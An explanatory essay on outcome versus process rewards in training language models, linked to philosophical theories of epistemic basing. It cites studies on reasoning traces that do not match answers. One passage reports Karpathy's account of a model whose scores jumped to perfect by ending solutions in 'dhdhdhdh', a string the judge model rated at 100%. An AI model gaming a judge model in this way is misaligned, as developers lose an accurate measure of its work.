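# Do language models have grounds for their answers? Rewarding good answers and rewarding sound reasoning

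## How language models are trained to answer and to show their work

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models to answer questions, and many current models write out some reasoning first. Training can reward the answer or the steps that lead to it, and these two rewards do not always favour the same responses.

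Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models at DeepMind on grade-school arithmetic. The paper includes an odd response to a problem about a man named Tyrion, who changes his face mask two times every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly multiplied three by two to get six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave 12, which is the expected answer.

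The researchers "lemon-picked" this response, meaning they chose it because it was bad, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. A good pupil would do both multiplications, but the sentence that should justify the second one is false. We can't tell from the text alone whether the model had the right idea and stated it badly or just multiplied whatever numbers were in the problem.

Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce false reasoning. In the training run behind this response, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and then trained on every solution that ended in the expected number. A solution containing "2 days in a day" was therefore kept if its final number was correct. Training on it raises the probability of the whole text, including the false sentence.

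### What the model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives the standard form. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the model assigns the probability

$$P_\theta(x_1)\cdot P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdot P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots P_\theta(x_T \mid x_{<T}),$$

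one factor for each token, given the tokens before it. Here $x_{<T}$ is short for all the tokens before the last, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To write, the program picks a next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The formula has no separate place for reasoning. A step in an argument and the final answer are both just more tokens.

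A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes the poem immediately. DeepSeek R1, a related model that the company trained to reason, writes several paragraphs about bowls, fins and rhyme schemes before the poem. On hard problems, a trace can be thousands of tokens long. A rollout is one complete attempt, including both the trace and the answer.

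The formula shows why a trace could help. Each token of the answer depends on all the text before it, so the model can use a figure it worked out in the trace when it writes the answer. But that text also includes the question, which may be all the model needs. Uesato and colleagues warn that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes to produce each token.

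### The stages of training

Language models are first trained to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model completes documents but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

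In the next stage, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. It still predicts tokens, but on selected pairs of questions and good responses, and only the response counts towards the loss (the quantity that training is designed to reduce). If the example responses contain steps, the model learns to write steps.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, usually of the final answer. Training with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

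Developers combine these stages in different proportions. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped to write, used about a million worked examples, about a million pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and only about ten thousand prompts for RLVR. RLVR played a far larger part in training DeepSeek R1. Its developers then collected about 800,000 samples, many of them reasoning solutions filtered from the reinforcement-learning stage, and used them for another round of imitation training. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models, each with a good deal of reinforcement learning, and then training one final model to match the specialists' predictions. A finished model may therefore have learned its way of reasoning from checked answers indirectly, by imitating other models that were trained on them. This is partly why it is rarely simple to say whether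 a model was trained on answers or on steps.

### Four signals

Underneath the recipes there are four basic kinds of signal. In what follows $x$ is the question and $y$ the response.

#### The likelihood of a reference text

Pretraining and imitation both use this signal. Given a reference response $y^*$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

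which shrinks as the model gives more probability to each token of the reference. Uesato and colleagues trained some of their models in this way on human-written solutions, and they class it as supervision of the process, because the target text includes the steps.

The signal only separates the reference from all other texts. Suppose the reference solution finds six masks a day and doubles it. Another solver might count six outings over the two days and allow two masks for each. That solution is equally valid, but this loss treats it as a different string of tokens, just as it would a false sentence. The loss gives commas as much weight as numbers, and it trains the model on any mistakes in the reference too. It never scores what the model itself writes.

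#### A rating

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. The usual way to turn such comparisons into a number is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

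Developers fit a reward model, usually a modified language model, so that its scores predict the recorded choices between answers. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer that scores two points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly, commonly with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

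A rating can reflect anything that raters notice and care about. A rater who reads every line will mark a response down for an error like "2 days in a day", which a rater who only glances at the tone and the last line would miss. Each response gets a single score, so the model is trained on a lower score for the whole response, even if the rater objected to just one line.

Another language model can replace the human rater, but this has its own risks. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a case in which a model was trained using another model's scores for its solutions to maths problems. The scores suddenly jumped to perfect. The solutions began sensibly but ended in "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judging model happened to rate at 100%.

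#### A check of the final answer

Where a question has a known answer $a^*$, a short program can do the scoring:

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{answer}(y) = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes its working and puts the result in a box. A program uses a simple pattern search to extract the boxed number, in Lambert's words, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and compares it with the correct answer, 77. For computer code, the program instead runs the model's solution on test cases, such as checking that a function for Fibonacci numbers returns 55 for the tenth.

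Unlike the first two, this reward is tied to whether the answer is true. The primes below 20 add up to 77 regardless of which answer people prefer, so as long as the answer key is right, a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. But the reward contains no information about how the model reached its answer.

Rewarding only the final answer gives little feedback on individual steps. Karpathy imagines a hundred attempts at a problem, of which three arrive at the correct answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a plain version of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, in which each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's mean reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean in Karpathy's example is 0.03, so each successful attempt gets +0.97 and each failure gets −0.03. The paper proves that, when only the final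 answer earns a reward, every token in an attempt receives the same credit, so a wrong step in a successful attempt gets +0.97 and a sound step in a failed one gets −0.03. If all hundred attempts succeed, or all fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Karpathy complains that this is noise, but noise averages out over enough attempts, which partly answers him. A step that tends to lead to wrong answers will turn up mostly in failed attempts, and training will make it rarer. Uesato and colleagues expect arithmetic to work roughly like this, since a faulty step there usually makes the result wrong. But averaging over more attempts will not discourage errors that do no harm to the answer, such as "2 days in a day".

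A right-or-wrong reward also doesn't measure how confident a model is in its choices. In an experiment in *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), the model's uncertainty at critical tokens fell during training, but it fell further in wrong attempts than in right ones, and by the end the model was more confident when it was wrong.

Outcome reward is still in use despite these problems. Models now work as agents that search, run programs and read the results before they answer, so a single score has to cover many more actions. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, still calls outcome reward spread over the whole sequence "the workhorse".

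#### A score for each step

The fourth signal marks the steps one by one. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) contrasts it with the answer check in plain terms: outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result, and process supervision gives feedback on each individual step. The scorer is a process reward model. It estimates the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct, given the question and the earlier steps, and it learns by reducing

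$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, v_i \log p_i + (1 - v_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big],$$

where $K$ is the number of steps and $v_i$ is 1 for a step that annotators judged correct and 0 for one they judged incorrect. The estimates $p_i$ can then act as rewards for the model that writes the solutions.

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. By this rule, the three lines of the face-mask response get the labels 1, 0, 0. The researchers also trained an outcome reward model, which learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. For that model, the same three lines get 1, 1, 1. The last line, "Final answer: 12", is true, but the step labels mark it incorrect because it comes after a mistaken step.

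A score of this kind can show where a solution fails. It does not separate the steps the argument needs from those it doesn't, because, as Lambert notes, the labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it is on the right path. It is also much harder to automate. Karpathy points out that checking a final answer is an equality test, while there is no comparably simple test for partial credit, so a person or a model has to judge each step.

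Strictly speaking, only the reference text and the rating reward resemblance to good answers. The first rewards resemblance to a given text, and the second rewards resemblance to the kind of text that raters preferred. The answer check compares one extracted value with a fact. Step scores are meant to reward valid reasoning, but they usually depend on judgements of whether a step is valid. OpenAI describes the benefit of step scores as a chain of thought "endorsed by humans", but people can endorse a step because it looks right.

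### Four questions to keep apart

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) distinguish two easily confused properties of a trace in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Dependence is the degree to which the model's answer would change if someone cut or altered the trace but kept the question the same. Sufficiency is whether a reader could recover the answer from the trace alone, without seeing the question. Whether the answer is correct and whether the steps are valid are two further questions about any response.

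| Question | What it asks | A case where it fails and the other three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Is the final answer true? | No clean case. The nearest is a trace that works out "true" before the model declares "false". |
| Valid steps | Is each step true, and does it follow from the question and the earlier steps? | The face-mask response, if the model took its 12 from the multiplication it wrote. |
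| Dependence | Would the answer change if someone cut or altered the trace? | A model that would have given 12 from the question alone writes a flawless solution first. |
| Sufficiency | Could a reader recover the answer from the trace alone? | "Three outings a day for two days makes six. Multiply by the masks per outing." Then: 12. |

The second row includes an "if" because nobody tested whether the face-mask answer depended on its trace. In the last row, each sentence is sound and the model may well rely on them, but a reader without the question does not know how many masks go with an outing. Sufficiency is still a lenient standard. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace before they test for sufficiency, but a reader can sometimes guess the answer even when the trace is missing steps.

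A clean case is logically impossible in the first row. If every step is true and follows from what came before, and the last step yields the answer the model gives, then that answer is true. So if a model gives a wrong answer after true and valid steps, that answer must differ from the one the steps lead to, and a reader of the trace will recover the right answer.

A model can write out correct reasoning and still state the wrong answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models logic problems built from true-or-false operators, some of which had invented names. On problems with seven operations in a chain, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors, and in all 31 its written steps were correct but its stated answer was wrong. When the researchers showed each set of written steps to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the last step had computed, it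 gave the right value every time.

A model's reasoning trace and its answer can also disagree when a user challenges it. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked Qwen3-32B where in the throat tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and then asked "Are you sure?". The correct answer was option C. The new trace reached C again, but the model answered D. Across 700 general-knowledge questions with repeated challenges, the trace still ended on the correct option in about half of the cases where the model first switched to a wrong answer.

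Of the four signals, the answer check directly addresses the first question and the step score directly addresses the second. A rating may favour clear writing and so help with sufficiency. None of the four can measure dependence, which concerns what the model would have answered after a different trace, because each is based on text that is already complete. If two models wrote the same solution word for word, they would earn the same reward even if only one of them relied on its steps.

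## What it would mean for a model to have grounds

People, too, can write out a sound argument and believe its conclusion for some other reason. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, call the missing connection "basing". A belief is based on a reason when the person holds it because of that reason.

Suppose Alice has plenty of evidence that house prices will rise but has never thought about what it implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* uses her case to show that someone can have a justification for a belief she doesn't hold. Now suppose Alice comes to expect higher prices because her horoscope predicts them. Her evidence is as good as before, but her belief isn't based on it. If the evidence had suggested that prices would fall, she would still believe the horoscope.

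People can also base beliefs on bad reasons. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey article on basing, describes Bobby, who expects to be reunited with an old friend because of a message in a fortune cookie. His belief is based on a reason, though a poor one. The article also describes Jessie, who has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion causes her beliefs but gives her no reason for them. So having grounds requires both good reasons and a belief based on them.

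To apply this to a model, we need a stand-in for belief. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as believing a claim when it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. This is a thin notion of belief, but it is enough to ask what an answer rests on. An answer could rest on the text in the model's context, including its own reasoning trace, and on whatever its parameters retain from training.

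### What makes a reason someone's own

Most accounts of basing require the reason to cause the belief or sustain it. But a belief can also have causes that it isn't based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives Alvin Plantinga's example of a man who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't part of his evidence for the pain. A trace could likewise affect an answer without being grounds for it, for instance if a model tended to repeat whichever number it had written last.

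Kevin McCain's version of the causal account comes closest to something an experimenter could try on a model. Roughly, a belief is based on a set of reasons if two conditions hold. First, each reason is a direct cause of the belief, so that intervening on the reason would change the belief once other causes are set aside. Second, the reasons are enough to sustain the belief when its other direct causes are switched off. A test of dependence, which alters a reasoning step to see whether the answer changes, addresses the first condition. Leaving only the steps in place addresses the second, and is close to a test of sufficiency with the model itself as the reader.

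The clause about other causes matters because reasons can be redundant. A model might be able to get 12 from the question alone and also from a valid calculation in its trace. Deleting the trace would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the calculation helped support it. So a changed answer is better evidence about basing than an unchanged one.

Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer is a harder case. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone, including the lawyer, badly wants to believe that he committed an eighth. The lawyer consults his cards, which he trusts completely, and concludes that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows this, and he recognises that it is correct, but without his trust in the cards he could not overcome his wish to believe the client guilty. Lehrer thinks the reasoning can still give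 the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman thinks the lawyer isn't justified if he holds the belief only because of the cards. If Lehrer is right, a model could have grounds for an answer it reached by a shortcut if it recognised a correct proof of that answer. Goldman's view is more useful for deciding whether to trust the next answer, because the lawyer will consult the cards again next time.

Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, rejects an assumption behind this dispute, that a person's reasons are settled before anyone asks for them. When someone asks what you base a belief on, you usually consider what supports it rather than investigate the history of your own mind. You can make a reason yours by sincerely committing to it. An explanation that a model writes after its answer doesn't automatically count, because Leite's commitments have consequences. People who can't defend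 a belief are expected to give it up or find better reasons. Qwen3-32B's reasons were not binding in this way, since it reasoned to option C when challenged and then answered D. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a related account, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason.

### Reliabilism and the choice of process

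Under Goldman's own theory, reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*, 2008). The required proportion is vague but well above half. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. When a belief comes from an inference, the premises must also be justified, and the inference must be of a kind that reliably leads from true premises to true conclusions.

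Under reliabilism, a model would have grounds for an answer if it produced the answer in a reliable way, even if it couldn't describe how. An instant answer about the capital of Germany could be as well grounded as one that follows a page of reasoning. But a correct answer can still lack grounds. If the model in the face-mask example really derived its answer of 12 from "there are 2 days in a day", it inferred a true conclusion from an unjustified premise.

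The theory has a well-known difficulty, the generality problem. Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief could be perception, vision, or the visual experience of a maple on a sunny afternoon. Each has its own success rate, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argue that picking any one of them looks arbitrary.

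How broadly we describe a model's process can change whether we count it as reliable. If a model gets 98% of 900 familiar maths questions and 40% of 100 unusual ones right, its overall score is 92.2%. When it answers one of the unusual questions correctly, the answer came from a reliable process if we describe that process as "answering maths questions", but from one that usually fails if we describe it as "answering unusual maths questions". Anyone who cites the overall score as a reason to trust that answer is using the broader description.

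Reliabilists have several replies. Jack Lyons would count only the procedure at work in the thinker's mind and the conditions that affect it, not irrelevant facts such as the colour of Smith's socks. This seems right for models too, but we would have to know what procedure the model uses. A model that multiplies whatever numbers it finds may do well on short word problems and fail when one includes an irrelevant number. Erik Olsson appeals to the descriptions that ordinary people settle on, such as "vision" for Smith. This helps less with a model, since people could describe the same output as "calculated", "remembered" or "guessed".

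Goldman doubts that we need an exact description. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique, he can reasonably call the technique reliable without being able to describe it. Most users judge models this way, and it works as long as the next question is like the earlier ones. Juan Comesaña replies that rival theories need the notion of basing, which faces much the same problem. He may be right, but a developer still wouldn't know which set of test questions to use.

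Some definitions of knowing require generalisation but not reasons. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, says that a system knows a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs it can produce grows without limit. By this standard, a short program for multiplying knows multiplication, while an error-free multiplication table has only memorised it, however reliable the table is within its range. A model could meet this standard without writing out any reasoning.

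Laurence BonJour thought that reliability was not enough for justification. His character Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour says that Norman is not justified, and a model that produces correct answers with nothing to support them looks a lot like Norman. Amia Srinivasan's example supports the opposite view. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She is right, and she has picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows her host is racist, even though she can't say what the cues were.

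People who use a model are better placed than Norman because they can look at its record. A good record gives them a reason to accept the model's answer, but it doesn't mean that the model had a reason for giving it.

### Reasons within the thinker's reach

Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker, which some take to mean whatever the thinker can discover by reflection and others take to mean the thinker's whole mental life. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, defends a demanding version in which a belief can amount to knowledge only if reasons support it as premises and the believer has access to those reasons. Hila's example is the existence of transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets. You have this kind of justification for believing that they exist only if you follow the proof, not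 if you merely trust that there is one.

A reasoning trace is an obvious candidate for reasons the model can access, since the trace is in its input when it answers. But false steps are in the input too, so an internalist like Hila would want the model to be able to tell which steps support the conclusion and to reject "2 days in a day" on reflection. An internalist who considers all of mental life might also count reasons that exist only in the model's activations, if those are mental at all.

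Even a model that passed this test might not base its answers on the reasons it could access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many internalists limit their theory to what it takes to have a justification, leaving out what it takes to base a belief on it, partly because basing may involve a causal link that is not internal in their sense. A flawless reasoning trace, even a machine-checked proof, can show that good reasons were available without showing that the answer came from them.

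A small demonstration by Fierro and colleagues shows how much depends on the chosen standard. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it said yes. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore failed a definition of knowledge that requires consistent beliefs. When asked for a step-by-step explanation, it gave a correct one, so they count it as having justified knowledge. But an explanation written on request doesn't show why the model said yes the first time.

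The same researchers surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The groups were small, about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, and they answered in 2024, before DeepSeek R1 came out. Their views on definitions are more useful here. The most widely supported definition, favoured by 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists, is that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean, for a model, a true belief whose cause is "motivated only by truthfulness". Most respondents in both groups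 therefore favoured a definition that depends on how the belief came about.

### Prediction, transmission and reasoning

The strongest denial that models have grounds is in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025). The paper describes text generation as a random walk on a graph whose links carry the probabilities of moving from one token to the next. On this account, a conclusion is just where the walk ends, and true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution, with "no internal symmetry break" between them. When people accept such text, they substitute its plausibility for evaluation and feel that they know something without having judged it.

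As an account of training on text prediction, this is largely right. Take a question with one true and one false completion, and let $p = \sigma(z)$ be the model's probability of the true one, where $z$ is a number that training can adjust. If a fraction $f$ of the training texts give the true completion, the average push on $z$ is

$$f - p,$$

so training settles at $p = f$. If 80% of the texts repeat a popular mistake, the model learns to give the true answer 20% of the time. Truth has an influence only so far as people tend to write true things in that context.

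RLVR changes this. With the answer check as the reward, the expected reward is $p$, and the average push on $z$ is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p),$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1. Training now moves the model towards the true answer even when most texts give the false one, provided that some of its attempts get the answer right. If someone swapped the two entries in the answer key, the push would reverse. The symmetry has been broken, and what broke it was a check on whether the answer is true.

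Whether a model has grounds depends on how it came to favour some outputs over others. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the finished model still draws every token from a single distribution. That is true, but it doesn't show that the model lacks grounds. Neurons fire by the same chemistry whether a person's belief is true or false, and nobody concludes from this that people never have grounds. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also allow that outside mechanisms can impose constraints on a model, and an answer check during training seems to be one such mechanism.

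Part of their argument still holds. Rewarding right answers still treats good and bad steps alike when both lead to the right answer. Training helps on questions without an answer key only if the improvement carries over to them. And a user who accepts a fluent answer without checking it has still not evaluated it, however the developer trained the model.

Hila credits models with more. In Hila's view, they reliably pass on claims that people have already justified, and they have something like what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes without reflection. But they lack access to the reasons why the claims are well founded. Hila infers that a model's output can be only as good as the data it learned from. This inference has the same gap as the random-walk argument. When a developer rewards a model for code that passes its tests, the result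 of running the code is new information that need not appear in anything a person wrote. Greater accuracy does not refute Hila's separate claim that models lack reflective access to reasons.

It may also matter whether the model writes anything before it answers. An instant answer probably rests on human sources the model has absorbed, with more weight on those relevant to the question and those resembling sources that proved truthful in later training. Pooling sources this way can be more accurate than most of the individual sources, as an average of forecasts often is, but it fails when the sources share a mistake. When the model reasons in writing first, the written steps can affect the answer, so the answer is more likely to result from reasoning. The difference is one of degree, because a network can do some reasoning within a single pass and a model can ignore what it has written.

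Reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer. At most, they could become the model's reasons for standing by it, as Leite's account would allow.

People are often in the same position as a model that answers instantly. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Many people can state it, but very few have worked through the proof. We don't usually say that the rest have no grounds for believing it. They rely on mathematicians who have checked the proof, and a reliabilist can call that chain of testimony a reliable process. Hila accepts this division of labour, in which each person justifies a small part of what everyone relies on, but adds that people have a duty to evaluate their sources.

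So it would be unfair to say that a model has no grounds for the theorem just because it did not run through the proof. But someone who learned the theorem at school can usually say roughly where it came from, and would doubt it if they heard that the proof was wrong, while a model may have no record of which documents shaped its answer. Most people have also forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia. Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief is still based on the reason that first produced it. If it is, a model's instant answer might be based on its training texts. But if the believer must still have the reason, having been trained on those texts is not enough.

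### Right actions with wrong explanations

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tries to settle the matter with experiments and concludes that the outputs of language models systematically lack basing. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In each round, it received measurements, generated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, selected a change and then received the result.

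One experiment tested a model on compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. The model could choose from 12 changes to make ten small benchmark programs run faster. It was given only indirect measurements, such as the rate of cache misses, which occur when the processor fails to find data in its fast memory. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. On one benchmark, it proposed a change called vectorisation to reduce cache misses. The program sped up by 1.27% at best, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.17%.

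In the other experiment, the model tuned the training of a small image-recognition network, with 24 possible changes and direct measurements of the network's errors. The pattern reversed, with 90% of its explanations matching the measurements and 60% of its changes helping. In one round it correctly identified that switching to a different training algorithm had made learning unstable. In response, it capped the size of each update, but the network's error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

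Actions therefore scored 31 percentage points higher than explanations in the first experiment and 30 points lower in the second, a difference of 61 points between the experiments. The 95% interval for that difference, 33.1 to 91.3, is wide but excludes zero, so the two settings probably do differ. If both rates cover the same rounds, the averages also imply that a successful change came with a failed explanation in 31% to 59% of compiler rounds, and that a correct diagnosis came with an unhelpful change in 30% to 40% of tuning rounds.

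None of this shows that basing is absent. The explanation score compares the model's hypothesis with the measurements, whereas basing is a relation between the hypothesis and the action. If the model chose vectorisation because it expected fewer cache misses, it acted on its explanation even though the explanation was wrong, as in the case of Bobby's fortune cookie. In the tuning example, capping the updates is what we would expect from someone who thought that learning had become unstable. A doctor whose correct diagnosis leads to a treatment that fails has still acted on the diagnosis. To find out whether the model acted on its hypothesis, an experimenter would have to alter the stated hypothesis, keep the measurements fixed and see whether the model chose a different change.

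In the compiler task, the average success of the model's actions fell from 33.3% to 20.0% when it could see ten past rounds instead of five. Chacón Sartori also cites this drop as evidence, arguing that a system that based its outputs on evidence should improve with more of it. But the drop shows that the history did affect the model's choices, even if it made them worse. Individual benchmarks also moved in opposite directions, with one falling from 50% to 0% and another rising from 0% to 40%. The paper does not explain how these averages fit with the 72% in the main experiment.

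The paper states that two domains establish "possibility, not prevalence". That is enough for its more modest claim. The compiler result is a counterexample to the belief that a coherent explanation always shows that a model understands why its action worked. The two domains also differed in the number of available changes, the difficulty of the task and, probably, how much good advice the training data contained, so the reversal may not be due to how much the model could observe.

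### Findings that would bear on each theory

Reliabilists and causal theorists can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model gets 99% of new arithmetic problems right, including strange ones, and no change to its trace ever affects its answers. A reliabilist could say that it has excellent grounds, but a causal theorist would say that the reasoning it wrote down is probably not its grounds.

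| Theory | What the model's grounds would be | Finding in favour | Finding against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal accounts of basing | The reasons that produce or sustain its answer | Altering a premise in the trace changes the answer in the way the argument requires | The answer stays the same even when the model cannot get it from the question alone |
| Leite's account | The reasons it commits to when challenged | It gives up an answer when someone refutes its reasons, and otherwise keeps it | It defends one option and answers with another |
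| Reliabilism | A reliable process for producing answers | Researchers identify the procedure, and it succeeds on new and unusual questions | The procedure fails when a problem contains an irrelevant number or unfamiliar wording |
| Internalism that requires access | Supporting reasons that it can bring up and assess | It separates the sound steps in its own solution from plausible false ones | It endorses both equally |

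## Choosing whether to reward answers or steps

Developers can't directly reward a model for relying on its reasons, but they can choose whether to reward its answers or its reasoning steps. The first two comparisons of these approaches, in 2022 and 2023, each found an advantage in supervising steps, but from 2025 most large developers rewarded answers.

### Grade-school arithmetic, 2022

The face-mask response comes from the first of these comparisons. Uesato and colleagues started from a single model with 70 billion parameters and used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with written solutions and whole-number answers. They gave one version five worked examples in its prompt, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They trained another version to imitate the written solutions. At test time, each version generated 96 solutions to every problem, and the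 researchers took the most common answer and a random solution that reached it.

The two versions were about equally accurate, with 23.5% wrong answers after answer-only training and 22.3% after imitation. Supplying an answer also took only one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution.

Human raters then read 200 solutions with correct answers from each version and looked for invalid steps. The rate of flawed positives, which are solutions with a correct answer and at least one invalid step, was 19.8% after answer-only training and 11.4% after imitation.

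The raters often disagreed, so these averages are rough. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% (about 16 and 10 solutions) if we count only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7% and 18.0% (about 63 and 36 solutions) if we count errors that either rater saw. Answer-only training looks worse either way, but the difference of six solutions in the first count could easily be due to chance.

The two versions differed in their training text as well as their reward, since one copied human prose and the other trained on its own. A closer test gave the imitating model further training on correct answers. Its wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its flawed positives went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a significant change. Rewarding answers neither improved nor did much harm to the steps of a model that already wrote fairly good ones.

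The researchers also tried reranking. They used a reward model to score the 96 solutions, weighted each solution's vote by its score, and then used the highest-scoring solution that gave the winning answer.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Flawed positives among correct answers (range across raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
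| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answer reward | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Reinforcement learning on outcome-model scores, no imitation | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
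| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process-model scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Surprisingly, the outcome reward model cut the imitating model's flawed positives from 11.4% to 4.4%, even though it was trained only on whether final answers were right. It can't have done this just by finding more right answers, because the raters read only solutions whose answers were right. Its judgements matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77%.

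Part of that agreement comes from how the two kinds of label treat early steps. If a solution goes wrong at its third step, the answer-based label marks all three steps as failures, while the human labels mark the first two as correct. No scorer could predict the later mistake from the early steps, so a good one will rate them as correct, as the humans did. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at the last step. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

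A model can therefore learn to write better steps without anyone labelling steps. Reinforcement learning on the outcome model's scores, starting from the prompted model, gave 5.5% flawed positives, compared with 12.4% for training directly on correct answers. The researchers warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. The results also don't fairly test what step labels can do, because the process reward model had only 1,560 labelled solutions to learn from and started from the outcome model's parameters.

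Better steps may also help a system decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. In one test, the process reward model scored the imitating model's solutions and chose the best one for each question. When the system could decline the 30% of questions where that solution scored lowest, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The answer-trained model's error rate fell about threefold.

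### Competition mathematics, 2023

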